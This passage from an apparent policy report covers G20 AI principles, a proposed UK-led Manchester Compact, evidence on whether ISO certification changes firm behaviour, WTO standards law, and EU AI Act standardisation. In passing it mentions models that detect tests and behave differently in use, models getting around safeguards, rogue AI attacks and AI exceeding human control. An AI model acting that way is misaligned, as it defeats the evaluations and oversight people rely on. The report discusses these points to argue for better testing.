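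Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said after the meeting that the EU wanted to encourage innovation. She also called for close cooperation on new threats, including recent attacks by rogue AI models, and said agreement among so many countries was "not easy".

#### National sovereignty

The principles call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions. The same sentence appears in the longer G20 (2026) ministerial statement issued that day. It leaves decisions to each government, which helps explain the unanimity. The EU can keep the AI Act, China can keep its controls on online content, and the United States can avoid federal rules, all while following the principles.

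This makes the principles a good example of a shallow agreement in the sense of Downs and colleagues. Members could easily score high on compliance in the future, since most already fund research and run supervised trials. To show that the principles had changed a policy, a researcher would need to find a government that dropped a planned AI regulator or narrowed a planned law, and cited the principles as a reason.

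According to Stan, the declarations also have a subtler effect, because governments cite agreed G20 language to defend decisions at home, and a sentence in a declaration is harder to undo than a speech. Shaffer and Pollack's argument that soft law can undermine hard law would apply here, since companies that want the EU to relax the AI Act can now cite a text that the EU endorsed.

#### Technical standards

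The principles are more favourable to standards bodies than to regulators. Members aim to promote "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", including international ones from standards development organisations, so that companies can meet a regulatory goal by different technical means.

A performance-based standard sets the required result and leaves the method open. For a fire door, it would require the door to hold back flames for 30 minutes in a specified test, whereas a prescriptive standard would state the material and thickness. Under a performance-based standard, a manufacturer can use a new material without waiting for the committee to revise the text. For AI, such a standard might limit how often a model helps testers plan a cyberattack and let the developer choose how to stay under the limit.

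The fire-door standard works because engineers agree on how to test a door. AI committees don't yet have an equally reliable test for most serious risks. A model can behave well in an evaluation and badly in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem because it mainly covers management rather than performance. Taken literally, the G20's preference would favour standards that are hard to write for the most dangerous capabilities. The ministers seem partly aware of this, since in their statement they also encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI".

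The statement is less convincing on who should judge safety. Ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Consumers can judge whether a model writes good emails, but they have little way of knowing whether it would help someone else attack a hospital, and the harm would fall on the hospital rather than the customer. Under Abbott and Snidal's theory, private standards need public authority behind them in such cases.

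### The proposed Manchester Compact

Three weeks after Britain joined the consensus in Chapel Hill, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the country would seek a global agreement on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. He told reporters that British ties with the EU, the United States and China could make the country an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In a speech to the United Nations, he proposed global principles and standards for AI development. Norway and Finland had launched a similar appeal the day before, and more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had joined it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

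The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon build better AI without human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for what it calls the Manchester Compact. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes G20 members will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027.

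| Guardrail | What it would involve | What negotiators would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can notice failures and step in | Which tests demonstrate control, and who can order a halt |
| Openness | Developers disclose known risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, the deadline and who receives the report |
| Independent checks | Outside experts check how developers manage risks | Who chooses and pays the experts, and what they may see |
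| AI for good | Developers build for science and medicine, and keep AI from bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor |

In the committee, Burnham went further on the third point and suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies, as the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows. The official summary leaves out this suggestion. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, asked whether developers would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the industry had themselves said governments needed to intervene.

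Britain wants technical standards to supply some of the missing detail. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit. In October the institute described more modest aims. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not intend to "mandate requirements", and presents the institute's work with developers as best practice that could later feed into formal standards.

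This is the start of an arrangement like the one in finance, where leaders set a goal and specialists wrote the rules. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes Gordon Brown's use of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis as Burnham's model. But Brown could turn to the Basel Committee, which already had members from many countries and years of experience writing common rules, whereas the AI Security Institute belongs to one government. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, but they would have no vote on its proposals. The institute would have to persuade them or take the proposals to a body where they can vote.

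#### Obstacles

The most obvious difficulty is American support. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His government is still willing to cooperate with Britain in some areas. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham's visit to New York also brought a partnership on AI in defence. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration is divided over its approach to AI. But even a sympathetic American negotiator could quote the sovereignty sentence that Britain accepted in September.

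Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs China as well. Days before the Chapel Hill meeting ended, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its best models from China. The fourth guardrail could deepen that suspicion. China may well agree to it if "bad actors" means criminals, but it will not sign a text that Washington could use to justify keeping advanced AI from Chinese companies.

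Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the British government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting has some logic, because a strict national law could drive developers elsewhere. But it also weakens Britain's position, because Britain would be asking other governments to accept obligations that it has not yet placed on companies at home.

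Britain will have less than a year between the Miami summit and its own, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that Burnham's plans could change dramatically before then. Even once signed, the compact could take years to have practical effect. In 2022, G20 leaders asked for the crypto tax framework to be adopted more widely, with detailed rules already written, and tax authorities will exchange the first data in 2027. If the compact took as long, it would have practical effect in about 2032. The AI Security Institute's warning, which prompted Burnham's announcement, concerns capabilities that may exceed human control much sooner.

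If consensus fails, Britain could gather a smaller group, which Enikos calls a "coalition of the willing". The countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish appeal would be natural members. Such a group could agree on a common way to report incidents, which would be useful even if others stayed out. Restraint would be harder to achieve, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Under the minimum tax, participating governments could collect the money themselves, so the tax reached companies from countries that stayed out. A smaller AI group could try something similar by refusing to admit models that had not passed independent checks, but Burnham's four guardrails contain no such condition.

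## Studies of whether ISO standards are adopted and change what firms do

If governments leave the details of an AI agreement to a standards body, the result depends on whether companies follow the standard and whether following it changes anything. AI standards are too new to provide much evidence, but companies have for decades used ISO standards for quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Like the newer ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, these are management-system standards. They require an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong, but they set no limits on defects, pollution or security breaches.

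### Counting certificates

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, usually a private firm, whose auditors compare the company's procedures and records with the standard. An accreditation body supervises the certification bodies. Each year the ISO Survey counts the valid certificates issued by accredited certification bodies.

At the end of 2025, there were 1,611,729 valid certificates worldwide for ISO 9001 and 739,390 for ISO 14001, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. A year earlier, there were 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). One certificate can cover several sites, and the ISO 9001 certificates covered about 2.4 million.

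| End of year | ISO 9001 | ISO 14001 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,106,356 | 346,189 | 33,290 |
| 2020 | 916,842 | 348,218 | 44,486 |
| 2023 | 837,978 | 300,410 | 47,291 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 676,232 | 96,709 |

The jump in 2024 is mostly an effect of reporting. China did not supply data for 2023, and the ISO 9001 count fell by 33.8%, as Kline notes in *ISO 9001 certification number*. In 2024 China was back with 651,851 ISO 9001 certificates. Without them the world total would have been 822,267, slightly below the 2023 figure. ISO 14001 also shrank slightly outside China. ISO/IEC 27001 grew there by about a third, from 47,291 to 63,350, so demand for security certificates probably did rise. (These sums assume that the 2023 figures included almost no Chinese certificates.)

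Smaller gaps remain in the certificate counts. ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) warned that totals change when certifiers join or leave the survey or change how much they report. The 2024 figures come from CertSearch, an online database of certificates. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), Global ACI's predecessor, told certifiers to use it from October 2024, but DAkkS, the German accreditation body, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce the rule. IAF (2024) estimated that the database's staff detect 20,000 fake certificates a year.

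Even a perfect count of certified companies would measure how many adopted a standard, not whether it changed what they do, because a company may already have had the required procedures for years or may ignore them between audits.

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones doesn't show what certification changes, because the two groups differ in other ways. Certified Italian companies have average revenue of €3.6 million, against €0.2 million for uncertified ones, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Accredia* reported in July 2026. Larger companies are more likely to have customers who ask for a certificate and staff who can prepare for the audit. Researchers call this self-selection, and the better studies try to correct for it.

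### Pollution at American plants

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has weak monitoring and penalties, the "weak swords" of the title.

Because cleaner plants might find it easier to get certified, Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's past emissions and record of regulatory compliance. They also modelled the decision to certify along with what happened afterwards. The difference they reported in *Covenants with weak swords* remained after both adjustments.

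In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They compare the standard to a club whose members share a good reputation. A plant that cuts pollution on its own may get little credit for it, but customers and regulators recognise the certificate, which gives the plant more reason to pay for improvements.

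The adjustments cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, a new manager who cares about pollution might replace leaking valves and also apply for ISO 14001 certification. The change of manager would not appear in the plant's past record, so a researcher might attribute the new valves to the standard.

Other studies found no relationship between adopting ISO 14001 and environmental performance. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four of them, including one by King, Lenox and Terlaak from the same year as Potoski and Prakash's work. Nemati, Zheng and Hu suggest that the effect may depend on how much a plant already pollutes. A heavy polluter might seek a certificate to calm the public and attract fewer inspections, in which case its emissions could stay the same or rise.

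*The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019) examined toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment, estimating the effect separately for low and high levels of pollution. To deal with self-selection, it used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a plant gets certified but should not otherwise affect its releases. It concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt ISO 14001 "might be an effective government strategy". This conclusion is cautious and covers one industry in one country. With results this divided, a single figure for the average reduction in pollution would be misleading.

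### Matched employers in California

The best-known study of ISO 9001, *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), analysed nearly 1,000 companies in California to see what happens to employers and their workers after adoption. Levine and Toffel drew the sample from data in which a company had about a 0.6% chance of adopting the standard in a given year (online appendix).

They used matching to address self-selection. They estimated each company's probability of adopting ISO 9001 from its recorded characteristics, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had a similar probability. For example, if two machine shops each had a 4% chance of adopting in 2001 and only one did, the other gives some idea of how the adopter would have fared without the standard.

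Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving firms, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

Matching can account only for characteristics in the data. A company that wins a large contract may need ISO 9001 because the new customer demands it, and the contract alone would help it survive and grow. An owner who plans to close next year is unlikely to pay for certification, so adopters would look healthier even if certification had no effect. Levine and Toffel's results are therefore stronger evidence that ISO 9001 does not hurt employers or workers than that it caused all the growth.

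The results for injuries matter more for safety, but they are the weakest. This is unsurprising, since ISO 9001 is about giving customers what they ordered. A company keeps most of the gain from better quality control, so a standard that changes little else won't do much for people outside the company.

### Certificates without daily practice

Some organisations adopt a standard only symbolically. A plant might write its procedures a month before the audit, fill in the missing training records and then ignore the procedures until the auditor returns. Aravind and Christmann studied this gap between certification and practice at facilities with ISO 14001. Ferrón Vílchez (2016) reports that certified facilities that implemented the standard poorly did no better environmentally than facilities that had never adopted it.

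Symbolic adoption could explain part of the disagreement about pollution. Suppose ISO 14001 cuts emissions by 10% at plants that follow it and has no effect at the others. If 60% of certified plants follow it, the average cut is 6%. If only 20% do, the average is 2%, which normal variation in output could easily hide. Two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same standard because they sampled different plants.

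It also makes certificates a risky substitute for regulation. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) called ISO 14001 a potentially excellent tool, but said that its writers had not intended it as a policy instrument and that it could be counterproductive without transparency and accountability. For example, if a regulator inspects certified plants less often, a plant that only does the paperwork gets less scrutiny while polluting as much as before.

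### Security certificates and breaches

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its security risks and choose measures to deal with them. It does not require any specific technology, as *Forecasting the diffusion of ISO/IEC 27001* points out, so two certified companies can have very different defences.

There is little evidence that ISO/IEC 27001 certification prevents breaches. Recent research has mostly studied who adopts the standard and what it does for business, which would not show whether certified companies are harder to attack. *Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation* (2026) examines whether organisations use certificates to make up for weak rules, and *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026) studies adoption in Finland. *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, by Wu,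 Liu and Niu, covers China and was supported by an ISO research grant.

Breaches are also hard to count, because companies may not notice them or may not disclose them. For example, if a group of 100 certified companies and a group of 100 uncertified ones each have ten breaches, but better monitoring lets the certified group notice eight while the other notices five, certification will appear to raise the number of breaches by 60%. American factories, by contrast, have to report their toxic releases every year whether or not they are certified.

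Comparing a company with its own past can also mislead, because the company could improve its security and still suffer more breaches than it did five years earlier. Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, notes that digital technologies, online platforms and remote working give attackers more ways into a company's network.

### Why firms seek certificates

Firms often certify to ISO standards because their customers want them to. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to certify their factories to ISO 14001 within a few years, and a supplier that refused risked losing most of its business. Certificates are especially useful to exporters, because a buyer on another continent cannot easily visit the factory. King, Lenox and Terlaak found that firms with distant or foreign buyers were more likely to certify.

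CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey of 861 users of international standards. They named quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards, and regulation and suppliers' requirements as reasons to keep using them. Small firms and European organisations dominated the responses. The answers probably overstate the role of quality and safety, because few managers would say in a survey that they wanted only the certificate.

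Governments can promote a standard without making it compulsory. Japan's environment ministry has encouraged companies to use environmental management systems to monitor and reduce their emissions, according to *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020). In the United States, many companies feared in the 1990s that certification would expose their environmental record to public scrutiny. US companies held only 4.5% of the world's ISO 14001 certificates in 1999. By Global STD's figures, they held 0.8% in 2024, while companies in China held 56%.

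How seriously a company takes a standard depends partly on why it adopted it. If a car maker only asks to see a certificate, the supplier's easiest response is to pass the audit while changing as little as possible. A buyer that also measures defects in the parts it receives makes symbolic adoption harder.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies choose and pay their own certifiers, so an auditor who refuses a certificate may lose the client, and years of fees for follow-up audits, to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation is supposed to limit this, but accreditors see only a sample of a certifier's work. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) also warns that some companies buy audits that look the same but have much less oversight.

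The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

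Gujarat's auditors measured something physical, so a second engineer could catch a false reading. An ISO auditor has to judge whether a risk assessment is adequate or a manager's training sufficient. Leniency is harder to detect in these judgements, so random repeat audits would probably catch less of it.

### The network standards that lost

ISO's most famous failure was in computer networking, where companies had a much stronger interest in agreeing. In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards to let computers from different manufacturers communicate. Computer makers, national telephone companies and governments supported it. In 1984 ISO published the general framework, which divides networking into seven layers. The detailed protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange messages, took several more years.

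Committee members settled many of their disputes by including both sides' preferences. Telephone companies wanted a network to set up a connection before sending data, as in a phone call, while many computer engineers preferred to send each packet of data independently. OSI allowed both, and one of its main protocols came in five classes, so two products could each meet the standards and still fail to work together.

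The internet's protocols (TCP/IP) were already in use. Researchers with American military funding had published the basic design in 1974, and the Defense Department's research network switched to the protocols in January 1983. The University of California, Berkeley, soon added them to its version of the Unix operating system, which many universities used. From 1986 engineers developed the protocols in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an informal body that anyone could join. It put its specifications online for free, while ISO sold its standards. The IETF's motto was "rough consensus and running code", and a specification could not advance far until engineers had built at least two independent implementations that worked together.

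From August 1990 the United States also required federal agencies to ask for OSI in many of their network purchases. But agencies could already buy working TCP/IP products and use them to reach a growing number of other networks, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. This was the format game with one format already in use, and each new TCP/IP user made waiting for OSI less attractive to everyone else.

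The contest between OSI and TCP/IP isn't a clean test of formal against informal procedure, because TCP/IP had a head start of several years and generous military funding. Parts of OSI also survive. Engineers still use its layers to describe networks, and large internet providers use one of its protocols to choose routes for data. The certificates that secure websites follow a format that ISO and an ITU committee developed in the same period. Still, the main OSI protocols lost because their committees tried to finish a complete design before enough people had used it.

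### Safety standards for a fast-moving technology

Part of the IETF's method would suit AI safety tests. Before a committee finishes a standard for measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack, two laboratories could run the draft test separately on the same model. If one rated the model dangerous and the other safe, the committee would need to fix the test. Finding the problem this way takes far less time than finding it in use after the final vote.

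But the kind of competition that led to the adoption of TCP/IP would not lead developers to adopt the safest AI test. Users can tell at once when two computers cannot exchange email, but nobody notices when a developer leaves out a safety test, and the product sells just as well. Costly safety tests are closer to the restraint game, where a fast, informal process could make matters worse by letting developers agree on tests that their models already pass.

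Management standards can stay useful for a long time because they leave out technical detail. ISO kept the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 until September 2026, when it launched a new one (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*). A requirement to keep test records can still apply after eleven years of technical change. Because a test of a particular AI capability may be out of date within months, a standard could keep the general duties in its main text and leave the tests to a separate document that experts revise more often.

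Comparisons like Potoski and Prakash's will be hard to repeat for frontier AI. They had data on thousands of plants that polluted every year, whereas only a few dozen companies develop frontier models and the worst accidents should be rare. Suppose ten developers follow a safety standard and ten do not, and the standard halves each developer's yearly risk of a severe accident from 1% to 0.5%. Over ten years, researchers should expect one accident among the developers that don't follow the standard and 0.5 among those that do, which is too few to show whether the standard worked. They would have to study smaller and more frequent failures, such as models getting around their safeguards or leaking confidential data, and would need every developer, certified or not, to report them in the same way.

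## How trade law and European law make voluntary standards binding

Companies hold many of their certificates because customers demand them, but governments can also give a standard legal force. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules press governments to base their regulations on international standards. European Union law gives companies a legal advantage if they follow certain European standards.

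### The WTO rule on international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about products or how firms make them. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs such a regulation must use the relevant international standard "as a basis" for it if one exists or is nearly finished. The government can depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate, geography or a basic technological problem. Legitimate objectives include safety, national security, protecting the environment and preventing deception.

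Article 2.5 also gives governments an incentive to follow international standards. If a regulation does so and pursues one of those objectives, WTO judges presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily. The standard remains voluntary for firms, but a government that doesn't follow it may have to defend its regulation in a trade dispute.

In *EC–Sardines*, Peru challenged a 1989 European regulation that let sellers use the name "sardines" only for a species found mainly in European waters. Peru's fishermen caught a related Pacific species. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, allowed sellers to call that fish sardines if they added a word such as "Pacific" or "Peruvian".

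The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in September 2002, holding that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. The Europeans objected that Codex had not adopted the standard by consensus, but the judges held that Article 2.4 does not require consensus. Peru still had to prove that the standard would protect European consumers effectively. It succeeded because the evidence did not show that most Europeans understood "sardines" to mean only the European species. The EU changed its regulation in 2003.

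A voluntary text had therefore overturned a binding law. The same could happen to a strict AI safety rule, since a government whose rule goes further than an international standard might have to justify the difference. The burden of proof gives that government some protection, because the complaining government must first show that the weaker standard would achieve the rule's objective.

### Which bodies count as international

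*US–Tuna II* settled who can write such a standard. Some fishing fleets catch tuna by setting nets around the dolphins that swim above them. The United States denied its "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way. Mexico argued that the definition in a regional dolphin conservation agreement was an international standard, and that the United States should have used it. That definition allowed the method if observers saw no dolphin killed or seriously injured.

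In 2012 the Appellate Body rejected that argument, although Mexico won on another point. An international standardising body's standardisation activities must be recognised, and its membership must be open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. Countries could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality but could not prove it.

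The table applies the test to other organisations. WTO judges have not ruled on all of them.

| Source of the text | Open to every WTO member? | Recognised standards work? | International standard under Article 2.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC and ITU | Yes | Yes | Yes, if relevant to the regulation |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | No, European members only | Yes | No |
| OECD | No, by invitation | In some fields | Probably not |
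| G20 | No | No | No |

A G20 declaration fails both tests. Most declarations would also fail a simpler one, because they set goals for governments and don't describe a product. G20 leaders could still use Article 2.4 indirectly. If they persuaded ISO and IEC to write a standard for testing AI in medical devices, the article would apply to that standard in every WTO member, including those outside the G20.

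The rule covers only goods, which leaves a large gap for AI. A robot or a medical scanner is clearly a good, but a chatbot that runs on a foreign server looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services requires judges only to take international standards into account when they assess certain national rules.

Enforcement has also weakened. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now stall the ruling by filing an appeal, because the appeal cannot be heard. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

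### The European route, step by step

European legislators once tried to write detailed technical rules for each type of product, and governments argued over them for years. Since 1985 the EU has increasingly left such details to standards bodies. The AI Act follows the same method, which works like this for a company that sells software to screen job applicants:

1. The European Parliament and the EU's governments put *essential requirements* in a law. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from the screening tool, but it gives no percentage.
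2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. They may refuse.
3. Experts draft the standard in a committee, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the result against its request and the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*.
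5. Authorities then presume that a tool that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Lawyers call this the *presumption of conformity*.

The company may choose another method, but then it has to show that its own definition of "appropriate" accuracy is good enough. If it follows the standard, the authority has to find any fault. A company that sells a high-risk biometric system, such as certain face recognition software, can also assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must hire an outside assessor, which costs more.

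### Two judgments on what a harmonised standard is

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought crushed rock for the foundations of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The builder sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it.

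In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It reasoned that the Commission had requested the standard, supervised its production and given it legal effects by publishing its reference. But the judgment did not make the standard compulsory, and it left the Irish courts to decide whether the rock was fit for sale under the contract. Meeting a harmonised standard therefore does not automatically protect a seller from a customer's lawsuit.

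If these standards are law, people have a strong claim to read them for free. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two organisations that campaign for public access to information, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled the Commission, holding that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed those interests.

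The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or require the Commission to post them all online. It also changes little at the drafting stage, because a draft has no legal effects yet. DIN (2026), the German standards body, offers the draft of the first AI Act standard from €149.80. Some national bodies let people read drafts online during the comment period, but a small charity that wants its own copies of several drafts could soon spend over €1,000. Standards bodies have a reason to resist free access because sales help fund their work. In late 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission over its release of European standards based on theirs.

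### The AI Act's late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards were to support the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

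The two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). When the paper was updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place and the rest were still in development.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April and August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss both deadlines |
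| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains its legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

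The schedule was optimistic from the start. The European Commission based its first request on the proposed law, so experts drafted standards while legislators were still changing the requirements. The experts had only about nine months between the publication of the final law and the first deadline, roughly what ISO and IEC allow for votes and comments alone.

CEN and CENELEC could also have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard lets an organisation start from its own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Under the WTO's code of good practice, standards bodies, like governments, should build on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU would probably rely on that exception if another government complained.

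CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard as a set of requirements and guidance for a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, about 41 months after the request. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. The maker of the hiring tool can therefore use the standard to show that it has suitable procedures, but it still has no harmonised standard to show that the tool is accurate or that the training data are suitable.

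### How the delay changed the law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, citing missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendment took effect six days before most of those rules would have applied. It delayed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12.

Legislators didn't have to delay the law, since companies can comply without a standard, but they judged that complying without one would cost too much. The voluntary standard had become so important to the law that its absence helped to delay it, even though neither CEN nor CENELEC had the power to change the law's dates.

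The delay will also have lasting effects. A company that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps to catch up. They allowed drafts that passed the enquiry vote to go straight to publication, and assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. This probably saved months, but it also left fewer people in control of the final wording.

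#### The Commission's fallback

The AI Act lets the Commission write *common specifications* if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or give too little attention to fundamental rights. It can do so only if it does not expect to cite a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. A committee of national governments must approve the text, which then creates the same presumption of conformity.

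The missed deadlines seem to justify using this power, but the July amendment listed common specifications among the things that were late. The Commission would need technical experts to write them, and many of the best candidates already sit on the standards committee. The threat of common specifications may be more useful than the specifications themselves, because it gives CEN and CENELEC a reason to finish the standards.

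### A code of practice in place of standards

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under a separate part of the AI Act. European Parliament Research notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Developers can use the EU's code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and finished the code in July 2025 after a little over nine months. They could work much faster than CEN and CENELEC because no national bodies had to vote on the text.

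The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign this last chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and to review the framework at least once a year (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026). They also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the models' written reasoning.

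*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), examines the part of the code on who manages these risks inside a company. Signatories have to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Although signing the code is voluntary, the report interprets its wording, context and purpose much as a lawyer would interpret a statute.

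| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts in CEN and CENELEC; national bodies vote | The Commission; national governments vote | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position in autumn 2026 | One for high-risk systems, none for general-purpose models | No sign of any | In use |

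The last row matters less to developers than it might seem, because the AI Act lets them rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. When the code opened for signature, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

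The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and what they changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A harmonised standard would not solve this problem without independent testing.

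### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI themselves, so they turn to standards bodies and thereby hand choices about values to people voters cannot remove.

An expert committee's technical choice of a test for the hiring tool can become a political one, because the committee is deciding what counts as discrimination. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes selects exactly those 80 people. It passes a test that compares error rates between the groups, but fails a test that requires the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, because 30 is only 60% of 50. To pass the second test, it would have to select 10 unqualified people from group B, reject 13 qualified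 people from group A, or do some of each.

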